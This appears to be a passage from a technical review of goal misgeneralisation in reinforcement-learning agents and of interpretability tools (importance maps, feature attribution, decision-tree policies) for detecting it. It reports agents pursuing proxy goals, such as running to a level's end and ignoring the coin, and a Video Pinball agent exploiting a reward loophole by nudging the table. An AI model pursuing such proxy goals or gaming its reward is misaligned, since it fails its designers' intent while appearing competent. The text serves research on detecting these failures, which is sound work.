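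Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor might pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. Someone who examined only the critic could therefore wrongly predict what the agent will do.

### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in a random place, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. (Other researchers later looked inside a maze-solving network to find out what draws it there.)

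In further training runs, the researchers placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, enlarging the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to find cheese elsewhere in the maze, but agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

This looks different from CoinRun, where randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels helped greatly. The kind of exception may matter more than the number. An agent that runs to the end of a level has a good chance of missing a coin near the start, whereas an agent that heads for the corner will usually end up close to cheese placed near that corner. But Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents learned the right goal from coins that were all in the last fifth of the level, so this can't be the whole explanation.

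### The yellow gem

In the second maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so its location could not guide them. The test mazes contained a yellow gem, which matched the old goal's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agents went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. This figure leaves out mazes in which they had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

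Leaving these out matters because an agent may touch an object it isn't looking for. In their smaller mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Whether choosing the gem is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the coin is still the right target after it has moved, because the reward is still for reaching it. In this maze, the training reward was for reaching a yellow line, which doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the choice goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

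The same kind of training can also produce a capability failure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the preference for the gem to the colour channel through which each agent had learned to detect its goal. Some of their agents navigated less well when the colours of the test objects changed. One had trained to reach a white line, which is visible in the red, green and blue channels. When it had to choose between two lines that were each visible in only one channel, it did worse than an agent moving at random. The colour channel can therefore affect how well an agent navigates as well as which object it prefers.

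### Keys and chests

In the fourth experiment, the agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while collecting a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and almost always worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it was distracted by the row of collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving one or more chests unopened.

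Unlike in CoinRun, the proxy and the intended goal weren't perfectly correlated in training. An agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would have received no reward. But an agent that spends most of its effort on keys and opens chests along the way does well when the number of keys limits how many chests it can open. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because opportunities to collect them come more often than rewards for opening chests.

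Collecting unnecessary keys may reduce the agents' reward only slightly. The agents used a discount factor of 0.999, so opening a chest 50 steps later reduces the value of its reward by about 5% ($0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$). Trying to collect the keys in the display loses much more reward if the agent never opens the remaining chests as a result. Average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from each habit.

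The agent's goal is also hard to state precisely. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies a regret-based training method, used a later version of this game and also found a proxy goal hard to define. The paper instead measured how many keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent gave too much priority to collecting them.

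Mixtures of goals may be common. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger used a simple environment in which they specified some goals to the agent and left others open. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose the one it did.

### Is it an agent or a device?

Armstrong and colleagues' script collected almost as many coins as a trained agent simply by moving right, which raises the question of when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues answer this question with a formal definition that compares $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$, the probability of a trajectory if the system is pursuing a goal, with $P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$, its probability if the system is following a fixed rule.

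Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They calculated the two probabilities as follows:

1. Any accessible square could be the goal, and all goals were equally plausible beforehand.
2. Something pursuing goal $R$ takes the best step towards it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise moves at random. Since nobody knows how erratic it is, the calculation averages over every possible value of $\varepsilon$:

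$$P(\tau \mid R) = \int_0^1 P_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon.$$

3. A device observes only whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and it has a fixed response to each. All such rules were equally plausible beforehand, and the calculation allows for random moves in the same way.
4. Averaging over all goals gives $P_{\text{agent}}$, and averaging over all rules gives $P_{\text{device}}$.

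The trajectories came from scripts that imitated four kinds of policy, not from trained networks. The first script took the shortest route to a goal in its usual place. The second took the shortest route to that same place after the goal had moved elsewhere. The third imitated a policy that had memorised a single route, and moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across that route. The fourth found the goal wherever it was.

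The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising policy, the difference between the two explanations is $30 - 14.1 = 15.9$. The trajectory is therefore $e^{15.9}$, or about eight million, times more probable under the agent explanation. If the two explanations start out equally plausible, the probability that the policy is an agent is

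$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + P_{\text{device}}(\tau)},$$

which is almost 1. For the capability failure, the device explanation is better by 3, which gives $1/(1+e^3) \approx 0.05$. The table's figure of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, so rounding can account for the discrepancy.

The device explanation doesn't fit the capability failure well either. If each move were chosen at random from four options, any particular sequence of 50 moves would have a probability of $(1/4)^{50}$. The negative logarithm of that is 69.3, almost the same as the device figure. The device explanation therefore fits about as well as assuming random moves, and it is preferred only because the agent explanation fits slightly worse.

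The result also depends on how little these devices can observe. They receive no information about their position on the grid, so none of them can follow a table that lists the right direction from every square to the goal's old position. A device that followed one would produce the same trajectories as the misgeneralising policy, and because the test is based only on behaviour, it would count as an agent.

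Applying the definition to CoinRun would be much harder. The calculation would need a prior weight for every goal the agent might have and the probability of a trajectory under each goal. One way to get these probabilities would be to train a new agent on every candidate reward and record what it did, but Langosco and colleagues consider this intractable. They add that the division into agents and devices doesn't naturally fit systems made up of several agents.

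### How low is a low reward?

The definition also requires the reward after the shift to be low, but does not specify how low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out this gap and proposes two reference values that could help fill it. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what the designers would get if they deployed no agent, so an agent that scores below it has done harm.

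The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designers want. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with Minecraft, a game in which players build structures out of blocks. A player might spend a long time building a city and then deploy an AI agent to help. If the world instead became a random arrangement of blocks, the city would be lost, and its value to the player would be roughly the orthogonal value. They call performance $V$ $\eta$-catastrophic if

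$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset},$$

where $\eta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the existing benefit the agent has undone. In their gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit.

By the first of these standards, the CoinRun agent does no harm. The reward without an agent is 0, and the game has no negative rewards. An agent that runs to the end and collects some coins by accident is better than no agent, although much worse than one that looks for them. The full scale doesn't apply here because it is meaningful only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. It is better suited to environments where an agent can do worse than no agent.

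### Following the wrong guide

In Shah and colleagues' clearest example, an agent followed an "anti-expert" bot around a set of coloured spheres. The bot always went to a wrong sphere next, and the agent received a penalty for each wrong sphere it visited.

This agent came from earlier research on how agents can learn from others and was not designed to go wrong. Training did not explicitly reward it for staying near the expert bot. But it was also trained to predict the bot's relative position, which may have made the bot an especially easy feature to use. The bot sometimes disappeared during a training episode, so the agent had learned to remember the order and continue alone, but the researchers kept the anti-expert present throughout the test.

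The example is close to the boundary between a spurious target and a spurious cue. The bot's route gave information about the order of the spheres, and that information became false. But the agent kept its skills and successfully followed the bot, so the example fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation.

In another example, the agent's own success caused the distribution shift. In Monster Gridworld, agents earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them without a shield. A shielded agent that met a monster destroyed it, using up the shield. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. When these agents played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples.

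Agents trained on 25-step episodes pursued the unwanted goal only partly. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes, probably because they had experienced what happens once the monsters are gone.

Tree Gridworld had no separate test phase, since the agent kept learning as it acted. It earned 1 point for each tree it chopped, and new trees grew more slowly when fewer were left. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 0.29 with nine trees standing and 0.09 with one, but only one in a million with none. At first, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then got almost no reward for a long time before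 learning to chop sustainably. In other runs, trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, and the agent never recovered.

This is a less convincing case of a wrong goal. The agent had never experienced the consequences of cutting down the last tree, and it changed its behaviour once it had learned from them, so it may simply have been inexperienced. Shah and colleagues count all of its past experience as training and the present moment as the test. While it was destroying the forest, it was competently chopping as fast as possible, which had always been consistent with its reward.

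They found a similar error without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values each, in which the computer asked for the unknown values before answering. When a new problem had one or three unknowns, the model usually asked the right number of questions. When there were none, it still asked a pointless question first, such as what the value of 6 was.

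### How hard these examples were to find

In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, a page of online forum posts, Kaufmann asked how much adjustment the examples had needed. Rohin Shah replied, from memory, that the agent that followed the anti-expert had needed none and the arithmetic example had worked immediately, but Monster Gridworld had taken considerable adjustment. At first, agents in Monster Gridworld learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Tree Gridworld was originally going to include shields too, but the agents typically failed to learn to collect them, and the researchers eventually simplified the game.

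Many other attempts failed to produce a clear example. In one, the researchers guessed that a language model trained to summarise news might learn that stating facts was important, and so invent them when summarising essays that had none. It sometimes did, but Shah recalled that the model generally behaved strangely rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

The published examples can't show how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to produce it, and Langosco and colleagues chose training levels in which a proxy would work. Shah and colleagues suggest getting a better estimate by changing features at test time that stayed fixed during training, and measuring what fraction of the changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

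## What importance maps reveal and what they miss

Langosco and colleagues exposed the CoinRun agent's mistake by moving the coin, but they first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. An importance map may help when researchers have no such suspicion. It marks the parts of the input that most affect a network's output, usually as an overlay on the agent's observation. If the map highlights a wall or a score display, the agent may depend on that feature.

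### How to make a map

The simplest maps use gradients. Let $x$ be the image, $x_p$ the brightness of pixel $p$, and $f(x)$ one output of the network, such as the critic's estimate of future reward. The pixel's score is

$$G_p = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|.$$

A pixel's score measures how fast the output changes when that pixel alone changes very slightly. A score of 2 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.02. The score doesn't show what would happen if a whole object disappeared, because that is a large change to many pixels at once.

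Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret and used blurring instead. They replaced the current frame $I_t$ with

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1-M) + A(I_t) \odot M,$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the frame and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the centre of a small patch and fades to 0 around it, so only that patch becomes blurred. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. The patch's scores for the actor and the critic are

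$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame altered. $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 patches for an 80 by 80 pixel image.

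A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output itself among the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used it on Atari agents and image classifiers. Working backwards from the output, it shares out the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among the neurons $i$ that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

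$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

The pixels' scores add up to the network's output, so researchers can sum them over the ball or a paddle to get a total for that object.

### What the scores leave out

All these methods show where the important input is, but not how the network uses it. Suppose one controller computes the paddle's height minus the ball's height, and another computes their sum. Only the first could play Pong, but changing either height by one unit changes the output of both controllers by one unit, so a map that records only the size of the effect is the same for both.

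A map can also miss a cue when another cue carries the same information. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle each contribute 1 to an output that cannot exceed 1. Hiding either one leaves the output at 1, while hiding both reduces it to 0. A map made by hiding one object at a time would mark neither as important. This is a serious problem for finding spurious cues, which go unnoticed in training because they agree with the intended ones.

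Conversely, the actor's score can be high even when its behaviour hasn't changed. Adding the same number $c$ to all $n$ logits leaves every action's probability unchanged but gives $S_\pi = nc^2/2$. With six actions and $c = 1$, the score is 3. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method, based on specificity and relevance, that aims to count only effects that bear on the chosen action.

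Memory can also make importance maps harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. When they watched it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the ball approached, the importance map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to that opponent by learning a precise sequence of moves that worked because the game was deterministic.

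The map doesn't establish this, because the network had a memory, and blurring the ball in one frame leaves the memory of earlier frames intact. An agent that had already predicted the ball's path could produce the same map. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory's contents by 1%. This changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, although they noted that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

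### When maps found the right culprit

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on a spurious cue they had planted. At the top of each Atari frame, they added a row of "hint pixels" showing the move that an expert agent would most probably make, and they trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents got random hints. Both kinds of agent reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart from the maps, which marked the hint pixels only for the agents that had learned to use them.

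The maps also helped non-experts. When 31 students watched ordinary videos of the two kinds of agent playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust. With maps added, 58.1% did. But this was an easy case because the hints were in a separate part of the screen and had no legitimate role in the game, whereas an opponent's paddle or an end wall could plausibly matter to a good player.

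Lapuschkin and colleagues found an unintended strategy that nobody had planted. Their agent played Atari's Video Pinball better than people do. After long training, its maps highlighted a few high-scoring targets but not the flippers, the two paddles that keep the ball in play. The researchers therefore looked more closely at the games and saw that the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid a tilt penalty. It sent the ball through one target exactly four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another target and scored there indefinitely.

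The strategy exploited a loophole in the reward, as in Kangaroo. The map showed the researchers where to look, and they then confirmed the strategy from recorded play, without relying on the map.

Their best-known example of a spurious cue comes from an older kind of image classifier, not a deep network. It recognised horses partly by a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The maps marked the tag, and the researchers then tested its effect. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

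Reading maps one at a time is slow, and people can miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped similar maps automatically, a procedure they call Spectral Relevance Analysis. The groups showed that a deep network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

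### Testing the claims people make from maps

Few published claims about reinforcement learning agents have had such checks. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims between them. All 46 claims equated the bright areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also proposed what it had learned. Only three (7%) had further experimental evidence, which in one case was just more maps.

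Atrey and colleagues also object that blurring or masking part of a screen creates images that the game could never produce, so the network's response to them may not be meaningful. They instead changed the state of the game and let it draw the new screen, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They mapped their own agents using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects, then tested three claims that the maps suggested.

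In Breakout, players often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel was bright on the importance maps, but its brightness depended on where it was. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer in one direction and brighter in the other, and moving the ball and paddle with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. This weakens the maps' apparent support for a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels, because if they did, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be bright too. The researchers measured only the maps, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would still have aimed at the moved tunnel.

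Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the agent travels along passages while avoiding enemies. On the importance maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character. The researchers proposed that the agent was using the score to guide its route. To test this, they reset the display to zero at intervals, changed it to random numbers, froze it, and made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, usually because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers did the most harm. But the display stayed about as bright on the maps as before. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and was statistically significant for only one of the changes.

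This result is less damaging to importance maps than it first appears, because the map identified something the agent did depend on. That was arguably a spurious cue, since a good player doesn't need the score to choose a route. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score or how much harm a given change would do.

The remaining claim, based on watching the maps, was that Amidar's enemies became brighter as they approached because the agent had learned to avoid nearby ones. This was wrong, as an enemy's distance and brightness had no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was statistically significant.

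None of the three claims held in its original form. Atrey and colleagues concluded that maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. Three claims about two games are too few to establish how often such readings are wrong, but the example of the Amidar enemies shows how easily people can see a pattern in a series of maps when there isn't one.

### Looking inside a CoinRun network

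In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues made maps from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They chose the third of their CoinRun agent's five convolutional layers, where they found the clearest signs of whole objects. The agent had trained for about two billion steps on randomly generated levels and failed about one level in 200.

Let $A(x)$ be that layer's activations for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the critic's estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. They measured each activation's contribution by a method called integrated gradients:

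$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x).$$

This method increases the activations steadily from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. The contributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, the whole difference between the critic's estimate and its estimate when the layer's activations are all zero. Unlike the gradient score above, the contributions keep their sign, so a positive one means that the activation raised the expected reward.

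The researchers then combined the layer's channels into a few features and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or enemies. The features helped explain individual mistakes. For example, the critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network had mistaken a curved, yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

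To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to block a chosen feature from later layers. If $v$ is the feature's direction among the channels, multiplying by $I - vv^T/\lVert v\rVert^2$ removes the feature and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage that the agent failed because of each hazard.

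| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits impaired the intended ability and little else, which is much stronger evidence that the features are real than a plausible label would be. But removing the buzzsaw feature did far less harm than making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

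Hilton and colleagues found features easier to interpret in networks trained on more levels. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84% for 100,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training forces a network to learn features that generalise, and that these are easier to interpret. They consider this hypothesis far from proven, partly because the judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

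Even a clearly labelled coin feature doesn't show that an agent is pursuing the coin. In these levels, coins and long walls both appeared at the end. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a critic that should raise its estimate by 2% when the end comes into view. It could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with similar results. They suggest this may be why some features had contributions of the wrong sign. The difference between these weightings would affect the estimate only if the coin and wall were separated.

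### The map of the misguided critic

Langosco and colleagues' gradient map of the CoinRun critic marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. This is weaker evidence than their comparison of images with and without a coin, because a large gradient shows that changing the wall's pixels would change the critic's value estimate, not that the wall raises it.

The actor's proxy, "move right", would be harder to find with an importance map because a direction, unlike an object, has no particular place on the screen to mark.

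An early version of the study, from 2021, used Hilton and colleagues' technique to examine how a CoinRun network responded to the altered levels. Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end, but raised several problems with the analysis. One was that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a slightly different version without the squares that show the agent's speed. The levels were therefore less familiar to the network than the researchers may have realised.

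They had also used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much those features contributed, so the coin feature might still have affected the critic, but too weakly to be selected. If its contribution had fallen, the early layers might have responded less to the coin, or the later layers might have given that response less weight. Hilton thought both had probably happened. Selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones would have helped to show what had changed.

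Hilton's last point was that a feature's label can be misleading when it is based on the patches that activate the feature most. Those patches are extreme examples, so coins may appear in nearly all of them even if coins have only a small weight in the feature. One feature in the original study had buzzsaws in all its example patches but often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature much earlier in the network than the next-to-last layer, where Trinh and colleagues found little sign of the coin. Both findings could be true of the same network if the later layers discard the information, but nobody has shown this for a single agent.

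### Are newer maps more faithful?

A map is faithful if it marks the parts of the input that the network uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common test, in which researchers delete parts of the input in order of importance and see how quickly the output falls. In the reverse test, they start from a blank input and add the most important parts first. Neither test requires knowing the right answer beforehand, but the results of both depend on what replaces the deleted parts, such as grey, a blur or an average image.

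In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared maps with behaviour instead. For each agent, they added up the relevance over whole objects and averaged it over 50 images to get a profile of how much each object mattered. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

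The researchers then changed the bricks' colour. Agents of the first two types lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them, so it is unlikely that the first two types were just more fragile in general. The profiles therefore predicted which types of agent would fail, but the experiment compared four algorithms and did not test every individual map.

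Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. Hitting the second ball earned nothing in one variant and a reward in another. They gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one ball. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Agents that earned nothing for hitting the second ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes went for it. Three other ways of making maps gave consistent profiles.

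These are the most encouraging results for maps of agents trained by reward. But Beylier and colleagues had to choose in advance which objects to count, and they acknowledge that their profiles may obscure relations such as distance and speed. For example, if a policy depended on the distance between two paddles, its profile would show only some relevance on each paddle.

Another weakness of most maps is that they measure an input's effect on the next action, while designers care about whether the agent eventually succeeds. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested this with a robot controller that had learned by imitation, not from reward, on 30 simulated tasks. They replaced one kind of input, such as a camera image, during one phase of a task and let the robot continue to the end. Because inputs can duplicate one another, they averaged each input's effect on success over 128 random orders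 of restoring the inputs.

The resulting scores identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than scores based on the immediate action. They also showed that one input can hide another's importance, since among pairs of inputs that seemed to overlap, replacing the earlier one made the later one contribute about 3.3 times as much to success. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases, so a map of a single moment could easily mislead.

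Some researchers still interpret importance maps without testing their interpretations. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describes a curiosity-driven CoinRun agent as focusing on meaningful areas such as platform edges and collectibles, but did not alter those areas to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Pandev's agents had trained on only ten levels, and Hilton and colleagues found most features hard to interpret even with 100.

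### Using a map to choose an experiment

A map is most useful for deciding what to test next. Greydanus and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents played poorly, and the maps showed that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts. So the researchers checked the reward and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them.

Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each reading of an importance map into a statement of which objects are bright, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. For the CoinRun critic, the statement might be that the end wall is bright because the critic has learned to associate it with reward, so its estimate should stay high there when the coin is gone, a prediction that an experiment can contradict.

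Researchers can also use maps to compare agents, or the same agent at different stages of training, if they keep the images and the method the same. Any distortion caused by an object's size or colour is then more likely to affect both maps equally. Beylier and colleagues compared agents controlling a simulated arm that pressed coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agents relied heavily on the sensed position of their own joints. Agents trained with buttons that moved gave significantly more relevance to the sight of the buttons.

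A dark area on an importance map is weak evidence that the agent ignores a cue there, because the agent may be getting the same information from its memory or from something else on the screen. A better check is to hide the suspected cue and anything that duplicates it, provided that a competent player could still manage without them.

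## Policies that can be read as rules, and what they showed about Pong

An importance map can mark both paddles in Pong without showing whether the agent compares their heights. Some researchers avoid this problem by building policies that people can read as rules. Delfosse and colleagues did this in the study that showed the Pong agents relied on the opponent. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) convert the screen into a list of objects, the objects into relations such as distance, and the relations into an action. A person can inspect the values at each stage.

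### From the screen to a decision tree

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named, human-readable concepts from which a model must compute its decision. In image classification, one function $g: x \to c$ converts an image $x$ into concepts $c$, such as an object's colour, and a second function $f: c \to y$ computes the answer $y$ from those concepts. Since $f$ never receives the image, the answer can depend only on $c$.

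Earlier concept bottlenecks mostly described one object at a time. This isn't enough for Pong, where the right move depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, so Delfosse and colleagues added a second bottleneck for relations. The whole policy is

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t,$$

where $s_t$ stands for the most recent frames and $a_t$ for the action. Building it takes four steps:

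1. The object extractor $\omega$ lists the objects on the screen. For each object, the list $\Omega_t$ gives its type, its current and previous positions, its colour and, if available, its orientation.
2. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a fixed set of functions to these objects. They include the distance between two objects, their horizontal and vertical distances, an object's speed, and the midpoint between two objects. The results form the list $\Gamma_t$, which can also include the original properties.
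3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units receives these numbers and learns from reward which action to take. The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, as for many of the agents in earlier sections.
4. An algorithm called VIPER converts the small network into a decision tree, $\rho$, which then chooses the actions.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test compares one number with a threshold, and the result determines which test comes next, until the path ends at an action. The tree stays small if its inputs include relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. One test on that distance shows which object is higher, whereas a tree with only the raw heights would need many tests, because each test can involve only one height.

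This example uses invented numbers to trace one Pong decision. The agent's paddle is on the right of the screen at height 80, and the opponent's is on the left at height 122. The ball is at height 120, 30 pixels to the left of the agent's paddle. In the previous frame, it was 4 pixels further left and 3 pixels higher. The object extractor gets these positions from the frames.

The relation extractor then calculates that the opponent's paddle is 42 pixels higher than the agent's paddle and the ball is 40 pixels higher than the agent's paddle. The ball is $\sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50$ pixels away from the agent's paddle and moves $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ pixels per frame. From these numbers, the small network gives "up" the highest probability. In the tree made from that network, the first test might be whether the opponent's paddle is more than 10 pixels above the agent's. It is, so the path leads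 to "up". A tree that applied the same test to the ball would also choose "up", because the ball is more than 10 pixels above the agent's paddle too.

### How VIPER copies a network

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The simplest approach would be to record the network's games and fit a tree to its choices, but the tree will make a few mistakes, which can lead to situations the network never reached, where the tree has no examples to imitate.

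VIPER builds on an older algorithm called DAGGER. The current tree plays the game, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reaches, and a new tree learns from all the examples collected so far. Repeating this gives the tree examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward. It measures this using $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the network's policy. For example, if $Q$ is 0.9 for "up" and 0.8 for "down", the tree's choice matters little, but it matters much more if $Q$ for "down" is −0.9.

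### What the Pong tree compared

The concept-based agents played Pong about as well as agents that learned from pixels. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 points wins, so scores run from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent for 20 million frames with three random seeds. SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the pixel agents 16.4, compared with a human reference score of 14.6 and −20.7 for random play. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human reference is 100, SCoBots scored

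$$100 \times \frac{17.2 - (-20.7)}{14.6 - (-20.7)} \approx 107,$$

and the pixel agents scored about 105.

A quarter of the time, the game also repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. This makes it hard to win by replaying a memorised sequence of moves, as Greydanus and colleagues suspected their Pong agent of doing.

The researchers traced the tree's path for one ordinary game state and found that the choice of action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This suggested that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. They then looked more closely at the opponent and saw that its paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay.

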